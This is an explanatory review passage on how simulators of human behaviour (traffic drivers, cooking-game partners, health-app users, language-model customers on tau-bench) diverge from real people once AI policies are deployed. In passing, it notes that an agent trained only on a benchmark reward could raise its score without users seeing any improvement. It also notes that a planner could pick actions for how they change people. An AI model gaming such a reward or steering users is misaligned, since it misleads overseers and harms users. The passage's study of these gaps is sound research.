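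They distinguish several standards for a simulator. The strictest requires it to reproduce whole histories of states and actions. A weaker one requires the correct return for every policy of interest. The weakest requires only the correct return for the best policy, which gives little guidance because the best policies in the simulator and in reality may still be quite different. Dann and colleagues choose the middle standard and look for the simulator that minimises

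max over π of |J_real(π) − J_sim(π)|

Dann and colleagues use one algorithm to search for the policy whose return the simulator predicts least accurately, and another to adjust the simulator to reduce that error. They prove that finding this policy is a reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step is an estimate of the simulator's error at that step. In continuous control tasks, which did not involve people, their approach reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

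However, a better criterion can't make up for a missing variable. Without tiredness, the reminder simulator has only one number to fit, the success rate q. At q = 0.42, its largest error is 0.32 a day, for daily reminders. The criterion of Dann and colleagues would give q ≈ 0.233, which reduces the largest error to 0.133, but the simulator then overrates daily reminders and underrates reminders every other day by that amount.

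Yet the model still predicts 0.083 a day for daily reminders and only 0.042 for reminders every other day, which is the wrong order. No value of q can put reminders every other day first, because without tiredness in the model, additional reminders either always raise the predicted return or always lower it.

The search for the worst error is more useful for detecting where the simulator is wrong. In the original simulator, it would identify daily reminders as the policy to check. But the search requires real outcomes to compare with the predictions, and the old log contains almost no long runs of reminders, so the developer would have to send daily reminders to at least a small group of real users.

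### Planning with a model of a person who reacts

Another approach builds the reaction into the model deliberately. The developer assumes that a person has some goal, calculates the person's best response to each candidate policy, and chooses the policy with the highest return given that response. There are two problems, one inside the other:

b*(π) = the behaviour b that maximises the person's benefit U(b, π)

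π* = the policy π that maximises the return J(π, b*(π))

Suppose users of the reminder app can turn notifications off. A user gains 1 from each prompted walk and loses c to the nuisance of each reminder, so they keep notifications on only if the average success rate is at least c. If c is 0.25, they keep notifications on under the old policy, where 42% of reminders succeed, but turn them off under daily reminders, where only 10% do. The model can therefore predict a reaction that never appears in the log.

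But the log shows only that c is no higher than 0.42. If c were 0.05, users would tolerate daily reminders, and the old log would be identical. The prediction that they will turn notifications off depends on the goal and the value of c that the developer assumed. This kind of model can represent a human response very well, but data from the old policy may not show whether the model is correct.

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) uses a related argument to restate Lucas's critique for learned models. Economists use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models to describe how households and firms make decisions over time. The paper separates the parameters for preferences and technology from those for the policy rule. If the preference and technology parameters stay the same when the rule changes, and the rule affects outcomes only through the actions it produces, then a model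 that has learned how outcomes depend on those actions can predict the effects of a new rule by substituting it for the old one. A model fitted directly to outcomes under the old rule will be biased, and the paper reports this bias in tests under a changed rule.

In the reminder example, the separate success rates of 50% after a rest and 10% after a reminder can be used for any schedule, while the overall rate of 42% applies only to the old one. The difficulty is that this assumes the two separate rates don't change. If a month of daily reminders makes users distrust the app, the success rate after a rest may fall below 50%, and that part of the model will be out of date.

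*ADAGE* (2025), a framework for simulating many interacting agents, lets the simulated people relearn their behaviour. Agents in an inner layer learn rules of behaviour that depend on certain characteristics, and an outer layer updates those characteristics in response to what the agents do. A traffic researcher could use this design to let simulated drivers relearn how to merge each time a cruise controller changes. The paper claims this helps mitigate the Lucas critique. It can't fully solve the problem, because simulated drivers pursue the goals their designer gave them, which may differ from real drivers' goals.

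Drivers can also change gradually between encounters. A model can summarise how a driver behaved in one encounter and predict how that summary will change by the next. A planner can then account for the possibility that giving way today may make the driver more assertive tomorrow. It could also choose actions because of how they change people, which a later section discusses.

### Learned models of people in 2025 and 2026

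Recent work still treats simulating realistic human behaviour as an open problem. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, points to a lack of systematic methods for basing simulated behaviour on the range of real human behaviour. It also reports that in scientific simulators, adding computer-generated data eventually stops reducing prediction error unless researchers calibrate the model with real measurements. The same limit seems likely to apply to simulated people.

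The survey also calls for models that learn how their transition rules drift and detect when the evidence warrants a revision. Such models would help when people's responses change after deployment, but only if data collected under the deployed policy reveal the change.

*Hierarchical World Models for Strategic AI Agents*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, deals with human adaptation directly. It divides a model into three levels, for physical dynamics, human responses and strategic outcomes. Its main theorem states that, when decisions require long-term reasoning about uncertain human behaviour, simulated and deployed performance differ by at least the Behavioral Adaptation Coefficient, which measures how much people's behaviour shifts when the AI system goes into use.

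Such a bound can't hold for every simulator. If the reminder simulator includes tiredness, it correctly predicts that the success rate will fall from 42% to 10% when daily reminders begin. The gap between simulated and real returns is then zero, even though people's behaviour changes a great deal. The bound therefore has to exclude simulators that already model the adaptation. It also has to exclude adaptations that don't affect the return, such as users thanking an assistant in different words.

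The paper reports higher accuracy than the best alternative, by 4.3 percentage points for routing software bugs, 8.7 for predicting which customer complaints will escalate, and 8.3 for medical triage. These gains suggest that the three-level model is useful, but they don't confirm the bound. To test it, researchers would have to deploy several systems, measure how much people adapt to each one, and check whether the gap between simulated and real performance is always at least as large as the theorem requires.

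## What happened when policies trained in simulation met real people?

In November 2022, 100 partly automated cars joined the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go waves. As of 2023, this was the largest road test of its kind. Some of the cars used a controller trained in a single-lane simulator. Researchers have also paired simulator-trained policies with people in a cooking game, and tested health-app algorithms on simulated users before real ones. Leaving human responses out of the simulator made some of these policies look better than they were and others look worse.

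### Training for a highway in a single lane

The CIRCLES consortium, which ran the highway test, already had evidence that controlling one car can smooth the traffic around it. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), about 20 people drove around a circular track until waves formed, and then one car switched to a hand-designed controller. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) reports that this cut the variance in speed by 50% to 80% and fuel use by 20% to 40%. But the track had only one lane, so nobody could overtake the controlled car or move into the gap in front of it.

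The simulator for I-24 had the same restriction. Jang and colleagues had used detailed highway simulations before, but those simulations run slowly with hundreds or thousands of cars, and their models of lane changing and car following need careful calibration. So they built the fast simulator described earlier, in which the controlled car drives between a leader replayed from I-24 recordings and 24 simulated followers.

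A policy trained in this simulator can benefit from leaving large gaps, because the car can then respond to sudden braking ahead without braking hard itself. Lichtlé and colleagues trained a closely related controller in the simulator and found that it saved more fuel when they allowed larger gaps. On a real highway, other drivers are also more likely to cut into a large gap.

Lichtlé and colleagues limited this by making their controller accelerate once the gap exceeds 120 metres, or six seconds of travel at higher speeds, and by using a reward that penalises long gaps well before that. Six seconds is still four times the default following time in the highway simulations of Veksler and colleagues. Lichtlé and colleagues also tested the trained controllers with simulated lane changes fitted to highway data. As described earlier, these cut-ins reduced the fuel savings on most test recordings.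 They also let more traffic through, because drivers filled space that would otherwise have stayed empty.

The controller that went on the road adjusts the settings of the car's own adaptive cruise control, whereas the one from Lichtlé and colleagues sets the acceleration directly. The road controller combines a low-speed and a high-speed policy, and the simulations suggest why it needed both. In simulated free-flowing traffic, the low-speed policy alone raised fuel economy from 36.85 to 49.22 miles per gallon, mainly by slowing everyone from about 72 to 52 miles per hour. The simulator has only one lane, so drivers can't overtake. Real drivers would, and much of the predicted saving would probably disappear. Before the results were in, INFORMS (2023), an operations research association, described a similar worry that slow, steady driving might open gaps that anger other drivers or let them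 cut in.

The table below shows what Jang and colleagues' simulations predicted for the deployed controller with 4% of cars under control. Cells with two values show results for two versions of the *speed planner*, a central program that sends target speeds to the controlled cars.

| Simulated traffic | Miles per gallon without control | Miles per gallon with the controller | Average speed without control | Average speed with the controller |
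|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.61 | 34.62 or 34.63 | 11.64 | 12.71 |
| Stop-and-go wave | 37.92 | 45.96 or 49.22 | 40.13 | 39.27 or 39.21 |
| Free flow | 36.85 | 36.84 or 36.78 | 71.90 | 72.09 or 72.21 |

Nearly all the predicted fuel saving comes from stop-and-go waves, where fuel economy rises by 21% or 30%. A field test on mornings with few waves would therefore show little benefit even if the simulator were perfect.

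Before the large test, the team drove four cars with learned controllers on I-24. Their simulations had predicted energy savings of about 11%. Afterwards they used the simulator to replay the trajectories of these cars and the cars ahead of them, and found only a small sim-to-real gap. This is good evidence that the controlled cars behaved as intended, but weaker evidence about other people, because replaying only a controlled car and the car ahead can't show whether drivers behind them or in the next lane behaved like the simulated ones.

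### What five mornings of traffic can show

The test ran on five mornings from 14 November, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). The cars drove loops on a 15-mile section from about 6 to 9:45 a.m. The organisers assumed that 5% of cars acting together could reduce phantom jams, according to Transport Topics' *Experiment Shows AI in Connected Cars Eased Rush Hour Congestion*.

A share of 5% is hard to reach with 100 cars. In the simulated stop-and-go wave, about 2,040 vehicles an hour pass at 40 miles per hour, or roughly 51 vehicles per mile of lane. Four such lanes over 15 miles would hold about 3,000 vehicles, so 100 cars would make up just over 3% of them. The share would be lower at any given moment, since cars driving loops spend part of their time heading back, but it could be higher in one lane if the controlled cars kept to that lane. Most drivers on the road may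 therefore have had a smaller share of controlled cars around them than the 4% used in the simulations.

The site was unusually good for measurement. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 cameras that can follow almost every vehicle along 4.2 miles of the 15-mile highway section. Researchers can use it to see the controlled cars, the drivers behind them and anyone who cuts in.

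Jang and colleagues describe benefits from smoothing traffic flow in both simulation and deployment, and Transport Topics reported that a few cars driving slowly and steadily had improved traffic. But it is hard to say how much of any improvement came from the learned controller.

Several things changed at once during the week of road tests, so the effect of any one controller is hard to isolate. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* that the modular design let the team use data from one test to decide less than 24 hours later which controller to run next. A difference between Tuesday's and Wednesday's results could therefore come from the controller, the traffic or both. The fleet also mixed Toyotas that accepted acceleration commands with Nissans and Cadillacs that accepted only cruise-control settings, and the team tested both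 learned controllers and controllers based on mathematical models.

The speed planner also complicates the comparison, because it could help whichever controller the car used. In one simulation by Lichtlé and colleagues, their learned controller improved fuel economy by 19.96% with the planner and 16.87% without it, so most of the gain there came from the controller itself. But a hand-designed feedback controller with access to live traffic data also did well in simulation, saving an average of 16.57% of energy across ten scenarios, and a policy trained to imitate it without those data saved 14.50%. If the real differences between methods are this small, five mornings are very unlikely to be enough to detect them.

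The cameras follow thousands of vehicles, but cars in the same jam aren't independent tests, because the same cause slows all of them. The number of separate mornings therefore matters more than the number of cars.

Researchers can avoid comparing different days by comparing traffic near a controlled car with traffic farther away on the same morning, but lane changes can distort this comparison too. If impatient drivers overtake the controlled car while patient ones stay behind it, the cars behind it will drive more smoothly even if the controller has no effect on how anybody drives. The comparison would also have to follow the drivers who left the lane and count any braking they caused elsewhere.

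A cleaner design would switch the controllers on and off at random in short blocks, with the same cars on the road throughout. The team would need many blocks, each long enough for a traffic wave to pass. Even then, one week is too short for commuters to learn that certain cars always leave a gap. The test could show how drivers respond to an unfamiliar controller, but not how they would respond after a year.

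Later work on the same highway depends more directly on human responses. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a learned policy that sets variable speed limits. The policy affects traffic only if drivers heed the limits, so the evaluation uses the I-24 MOTION cameras to study its effect from the driver's perspective. Veksler and colleagues cite low and inconsistent compliance with variable speed limit signs as a reason to control gaps between cars instead. Their controller improved average speed by up to 10.6% over ordinary traffic, but only in simulation.

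They also point out a flaw in how researchers often measure success in simulations. If a controller holds up traffic at the entrance to the simulated road, the average speed of the cars already on it rises, although drivers waiting outside are worse off. Veksler and colleagues therefore count cars waiting to enter as having a speed of zero. A road test can mislead in the same way if the cameras cover only the stretch where traffic improved.

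For self-driving cars, most comparisons between replayed and reactive traffic still take place entirely in simulation. As described earlier, planners on the nuPlan benchmark score lower when the traffic reacts, and a more realistic traffic model can reverse the ranking of two planners. The choice of simulator therefore affects how planners are evaluated, but determining which simulator is right requires testing the same planners among real people.

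### Cooking with a partner who isn't a copy

Games allow much better controlled experiments, because researchers can assign people to policies at random. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks sharing a kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

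Carroll and colleagues chose a cooperative game because wrong assumptions about people do more harm there than in a competitive game. Many game-playing programs learn through *self-play*, playing against copies of themselves. In a competitive game such as Go, the program wins more easily if a human opponent plays worse than the copy. Carroll and colleagues give two small decision trees as examples. In the competitive one, the program's predicted score is 3 points, and it gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, its predicted score is 8 points, but it gets 1 because its plan depended on the person choosing the best option.

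The study compared three kinds of agent. One learned through self-play, one in a population of agents that trained with each other, and one with a simulated human. The simulated human was a neural network trained by *behaviour cloning*, which means it learned to predict which action a person would take in each situation. All three agents used the same learning algorithm.

The simulated human was a crude model trained on about eight recorded games in each of five kitchens. It sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into its partner, so the researchers made it take a random action whenever it had stayed in the same place for three steps. It also had no memory of how its partner had behaved earlier in the game.

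Carroll and colleagues first tested the agents with another simulated human, fitted to the other half of the recordings. The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with this stand-in, and struggled to match even a program that only imitated people. The agents trained with a simulated human did much better.

Then 60 people recruited online each played with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the simulated human again did best overall, with a statistically significant lead over both of the others. It beat them in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the two in the remaining kitchens. In some cases, teams of this agent and a person outscored teams of two people.

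The simulation predicted the right winner but exaggerated the margin. Carroll and colleagues suspect that it underestimated the self-play agents because real people adapt to their partner and the simulated human couldn't. In one cramped kitchen, the self-play agent always carried a finished soup to the right and then down, even when its partner stood in the way. People could learn to keep clear, but the simulated human kept blocking the route.

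This is the opposite of the reminder app, where a policy does worse than its simulator predicts because users tire. In Overcooked, the people and the agent have the same goal, and people will go to some trouble to make the partnership work. A simulator that leaves out this adaptation underestimates how well awkward policies will score. The score doesn't measure how annoying it is to work around an inflexible partner, so a high score for an awkward policy doesn't show that the policy is good.

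The simulated human's lack of memory also limited the better agent. Because its training partner never learned, the agent could not discover that a person can pick up a routine. For example, an agent might do well to behave predictably for the first minute so that its partner can learn what to expect. Carroll and colleagues list models of people who learn as future work.

The simulated human was a poor model of people, but training with it may have helped because it did things a self-play agent would never do. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot. When a person began filling the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for a soup that never came. In another kitchen, which has a circular path, they usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction and kept colliding with people who went the other way. The agents trained with the simulated human learned to use both pots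 and often adapted to the person's route. These habits are useful with almost any human partner, so the simulated human didn't have to predict each person's moves accurately.

An experiment with planning algorithms shows that this tolerance has limits. A planner did well when it had an exact model of its simulated partner. But when it had a model of one simulated human and played with the other, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse, although both simulated humans had learned from the same kind of games. To keep the calculations manageable, the researchers had removed all randomness from the simulated humans in this test, which probably made the planner rely too much on specific predictions. The learning agents had trained with a partner whose actions varied, so they had some practice responding to unexpected moves.

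The agents' advantage might then come from variety in training rather than from any resemblance to people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because training in a population should also make agents more robust, yet agents trained that way still did badly with people. But agents that train together can develop similar habits, so a population may not vary in ways that matter to a human partner.

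Later studies tried to provide more useful variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduces CoMeDi, a method that looks for many different *conventions*, or shared habits, such as the direction both cooks walk. In a test with 25 people in the kitchen with the circular path, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents that scored better than an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25. The p-value of 0.045 is weak evidence, given four agents and a single kitchen.

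The same test may help explain why the method worked. Of the 5,000 observations CoMeDi encountered while playing with people, 2,349 matched one particular convention with a probability above 50%. The other 2,651 didn't clearly fit any single convention, so copying one human routine would probably not have been enough. An agent prepared for a range of habits has an advantage in such a game, even if none of its training partners is a good model of any one person.

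Training with varied partners doesn't help if they leave out something people care about. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that trained with varied partners who all wanted to score as many points as possible. It was then paired with a partner who disliked onions and wanted to make tomato soup. The agent still added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soups worthless. The paper proposes including training partners with preferences that don't maximise the score.

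The design of these experiments also affects which human responses they can detect. In the study by Carroll and colleagues, each person played with only one kind of agent and had five games to get used to it. In *CooT* (2025), each person played with seven agents in each of three kitchens, for a total of 21 games. This gives more comparisons per person and cancels out differences in skill between people. But people had only one game to adapt to each partner in a given kitchen, and they may have carried over habits from the previous partner. An agent that people play well with only after practice would probably look worse in this design.

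### Health apps that keep learning

People habituate to health prompts more slowly than they respond to anything in a seven-minute traffic jam or a cooking game, and trials have far fewer participants than a simulator can provide. The Oralytics toothbrushing team used simulated participants to help design the reward, but reduced its dependence on the simulator by having the algorithm keep learning from real participants during the trial. The I-24 team, by contrast, trained its policy in the simulator and could change only which controller it used between mornings.

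The reminder app shows why continued learning can make up for a crude simulator. Suppose the app starts with the simulator's estimate that every reminder has a 42% chance of success, and sends reminders on two consecutive days to 72 people, the number who took part in Oralytics. The simulator predicts about 30 successes on the second day, but if everyone is tired, there will be only about 7. An algorithm that tracks whether it sent a reminder the day before can learn from this one day that a second reminder in a row rarely works, and switch to reminders every other day after sending each user only one useless reminder.

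This works because tiredness shows up quickly, the state includes its cause, and it wears off. If too many reminders made people delete the app, the algorithm would learn this only by losing participants. A simulator is most useful for responses like deleting the app, even if their simulated strength is a guess.

The Oralytics simulator includes a guess at the factor by which users' responsiveness drops after too many prompts. Designers can vary this factor and reject any algorithm that keeps sending prompts when the drop is large. For this they need only a range that includes the true value, but they would need a much better estimate to decide whether four prompts a week are better than five.

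A crude simulator can also be good enough to train a policy that does much better than the existing one. The DiDi policy from the previous section improved results with real drivers even though its simulators made some implausible predictions about bonuses. The policy probably succeeded in part because its developers had restricted training to situations where those mistakes mattered less.

But a successful trial may not test the simulator's rule for habituation. If the algorithm learns to send prompts sparingly, few participants will receive too many, so the results could be the same whether people tire of prompts quickly or hardly at all.

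## How closely do language models that play users resemble real users?

Simulating a participant in a toothbrushing trial only requires producing a number for how well they brushed, but simulating a user of a chat assistant requires writing whole messages, so developers usually use a language model. In most comparisons with real people, these models have been more polite and more forthcoming, and assistants have often completed more tasks with the models than with the people.

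### How a simulated user works

Much of this research uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for a shop or an airline. The designer prompts the model playing the customer with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and facts like a postcode and an order number. The prompt can also include rules of behaviour and a persona, such as a customer who cares about details. τ-bench's rules require the model to reveal information gradually and not to invent any.

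At each turn, the model reads its prompt and the conversation so far, then writes the customer's next message. The agent, which sees this message but not the prompt, looks up or changes records in a database and replies. Once the customer has what they wanted, the model sends a stop signal. A program then gives the agent a reward of 1 if the final database and the agent's answers contain what the task required, and 0 otherwise.

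This design causes some faults. The model has every relevant fact in its prompt from the start, while a real customer may have to hunt for the order number. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* describes a simulated patient who volunteers their age and every symptom. Real patients forget or withhold things, and part of a doctor's skill is asking the right question. Simulated users also remember long answers much better than people do, and they have no preferences beyond those in the prompt. A simulated shopper looking for the best espresso machine accepts the first reasonable one, whereas a person might think about having to scrub it every week.

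Language models that play users don't reliably follow the rules in their prompts. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checked whether simulated customers followed their instructions on τ-bench tasks. In nearly a quarter of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, the customer had broken an instruction. In one, the customer gave a phone number before the agent had asked for it, so the agent could skip a step the task was meant to test.

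### The same tasks with people and with models

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people recruited online. They also had 31 language models play the same customers in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent (GPT-5.2). Three separate groups of participants each covered all the tasks, producing 495 conversations in total, so the researchers could measure how much people differ from one another.

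They compared four kinds of behaviour:

- **Communication style** includes politeness and message length. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% for people.
- **Information pattern** covers how much the customer reveals and how early. UserLM-8B, a model built to play users, gave 4.8 names, numbers or similar identifiers per turn, while people gave 2.6.
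- **Clarification** covers questions and expressions of doubt. GPT-4o sounded unsure in 14.6% of turns, twice as often as people.
- **Error reaction** covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people.

For each metric, with value M for the model and H for people, the score is

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

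GPT-4o therefore scores about 48 for polite turns and 7 for short ones. Averaging the metrics gives one score for each kind of behaviour.

The researchers' User-Sim Index averages these four scores and two others. Outcome calibration compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The other score compares the ratings that models and people give the agent in a survey afterwards. The table shows the scores for people compared with other people, for the model with the highest index, and for a model with which the agent's success rates were unusually close to its rates with people.

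| Measure | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Outcome calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

The index weights all six scores equally, and the style score even counts dashes, so a simulator can lose many points for differences that don't affect the agent's reward. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sounds very unlike a customer, yet on outcome calibration it matches people as well as they match each other. That match could be luck, since a simulated customer who is unusually helpful in one way and unusually confusing in another can produce a realistic success rate.

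The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. It did worse with all four models built to play users or sound human, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions. When a simulated customer loses track of the request, the task becomes harder but not more realistic.

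One of their airline examples shows how a simulated customer can make the agent's work easier. The agent points out that a reservation is for a different trip from the one the customer wants to change. The customer, played by GPT-4o, apologises and asks the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway. In the same task, a human customer faced with a mix-up replied only "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it.

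Prompting a model to correct one behaviour can make others less realistic. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share of uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt for one model, so better prompts may exist.

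The human data also have weaknesses. The participants were playing a role and lost nothing if a refund failed, so real customers may be angrier or give up sooner. All of the participants lived in the United States. The researchers also used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants played their role badly. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had considered acceptable. If terse or uncooperative participants were more likely to be rejected, the remaining sample would look more like the simulators.

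The behavioural scores rely mostly on matching words and phrases. The error-reaction score counts these matches in every turn, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake, so it doesn't directly measure how people respond to errors. The researchers repeated the test with five of the simulators and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the simulators' ranking stayed largely the same. However, they collected no new human conversations with that agent.

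### When the automatic reward and the user disagree

Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had completed their task. Participants said it had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and that it had failed or only partially succeeded in 33% of those τ-bench scored as successes. They were therefore no more likely to report success when the agent had earned τ-bench's reward than when it hadn't.

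Users can be wrong too, since a customer may leave satisfied without noticing that the agent sent the refund to the wrong account. The benchmark also has known errors in its tasks and rewards, and it accepts only one final database state even if another would satisfy the customer. Still, an agent trained only on this reward could improve its score without users noticing any improvement.

A simulated user's opinion of the agent is also an unreliable substitute for a real user's. On average, GPT-5.1's ratings exceeded people's by 55% of the rating scale for the agent's human-likeness and by 18% of the scale for its overall performance. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

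### Reactions to bad service

Zhou and colleagues used one main agent, so their study can't show whether simulated users respond realistically when the agent gets worse. Developers need to know this because training keeps changing the agent. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested this with two shopping assistants, a helpful one and a bad one that misread keywords, focused on trivial details and searched a degraded product index. The Google researchers collected 4,146 conversations with 897 paid participants, randomly assigning about a fifth of the shopping tasks to the bad assistant. Participants then rated their experience turn by turn. The average frustration score was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one.

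The researchers built three simulators with Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which told it to quit if it got too annoyed. The second also received the three most similar real conversations at each turn. The researchers fine-tuned the third on the real conversations. For the main test, the second and third used only conversations with the good assistant, and all three simulators then talked to the bad one.

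The two simulators that used human data became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people did. The prompted simulator mostly failed to adapt, and *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), a shorter account of the study, describes it as unnaturally polite and patient. Data from people using one assistant can therefore help a simulator respond realistically to a different one, at least for this kind of bad service.

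However, a language model judged the frustration in these test conversations. Its ratings correlated only weakly (about 0.17) with participants' own, and it exaggerated the difference between the two assistants. Human raters who read the conversations did no better, so part of the difficulty is inferring feelings from text. The test shows that the simulators sounded more frustrated, but it doesn't show that they would give up when a real shopper would.

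A simulator can react realistically and still be easy to distinguish from a person. A classifier trained on *ConvApparel* told human and simulated conversations apart with 99% accuracy, even though two of the simulators reacted fairly realistically. A classifier using only counts of words and word pairs was 92% accurate. In *TRACER* (2026), human judges identified the real user in over 98% of comparisons with general-purpose models but in only 49.5% of comparisons with a model trained for the role, which is no better than guessing. This result doesn't show how the trained model would respond to an unfamiliar assistant.

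Real customers can also decide not to buy, which is hard to study with people who are paid to shop. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, and 793 of these conversations led to a payment. At several points in a conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and a second model rated how close the customer seemed to buying in the real and simulated messages, from 0 to 4. It rated the simulated messages 0.09 points higher than the real ones for customers who later paid and 0.40 points higher for those who didn't.

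Both figures are positive, so the simulator overstated people's interest. But Chen treats the difference between the two groups as the main evidence of failure, and even a perfect simulator would probably show such a difference. A real customer's "not now" is a clue that they won't buy, and a simulator given only the earlier conversation lacks that clue. When Chen told the simulator it could lose interest, its average error fell to about a fifth, while the difference between groups remained. Chen concludes that prompting doesn't solve the problem, but the prompt may have worked better than that conclusion suggests.

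### Differences between groups of users

An average over all users can hide large differences between groups. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. In the United States, they compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The calibration error is the average gap between success rates with real and simulated users across difficulty levels.

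| Group | Agent success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, ages 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, ages 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, ages 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The dialect gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. Because the study selected for race and dialect together, it can't show which features of the conversations caused the gap.

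Some of the calibration error probably comes from the way Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. They classified a task as hardest if the agent failed in all five simulated runs, then used the 0% from those same runs as the simulated success rate. But an agent that solves a task 20% of the time will still fail all five runs about a third of the time. Part of the gap between this 0% and real users' 30.8% success on these tasks therefore reflects bad luck in the simulated runs. This doesn't explain the gap between dialects, since all users' tasks came from the same set.

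The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The user was the main cause of 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. Real customers misunderstand things or complete only part of the request, so a developer who fixes only the failures found in simulation will miss many of the failures that these mistakes cause.

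Seshadri and colleagues added a typical name and a city to the simulator's prompt to indicate where the user came from. This reduced the calibration error by 7.9 points for Indian users but increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyan users.

### Do more capable models make better users?

Zhou and colleagues compared each model's index with its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chat models. Newer GPT models tended to do better on both, with the index rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. The other families showed no reliable improvement. The index was 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 61.7 for the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it was 66.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.2 for Claude Opus 4. In a different test, *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) found that GPT-5 was not much better at imitating particular users than a base model with 8 billion parameters.

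A likely reason is that companies train these models to be good assistants, which means being clear and patient and giving complete answers. Real customers are often unclear and impatient, and leave out details. A more capable model should be better at keeping track of its role and following a complicated prompt, but it also has more knowledge that its character shouldn't have.

None of the 31 models in Zhou and colleagues' study is among the latest. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as τ-bench customers. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of its conversations with them, compared with a reported 63.6% with people. Zhou and colleagues also obtained 63.6%, but with the older GPT-5.2 agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the gap comes from the better agent. The differences between simulators don't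 depend on the human figure. The GPT-5.5 agent succeeded only about 48% of the time when a model without assistant training played the customer.

The choice of simulator can change which agent scores higher. In the coding benchmark *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 25.3% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user. When GPT-5.5 played the user instead, Opus 4.8 solved 30.7% and GPT-5.5 solved 24.0%.

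The newest models are not simply too agreeable, either. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real chats in which the assistant had clearly disagreed or agreed with a claim the user made, and had several models write the user's next message. The table shows how often these messages disputed what the assistant had written or insisted on the user's position.

| Who wrote the reply | After disagreement | After agreement |
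|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The Claude figures come from about 200 conversations and the others from nearly 1,800. GPT-6.1 Sol also classified which replies counted as pushback, using a written definition. Huang collected no human labels to check those classifications, so the exact rates are uncertain.

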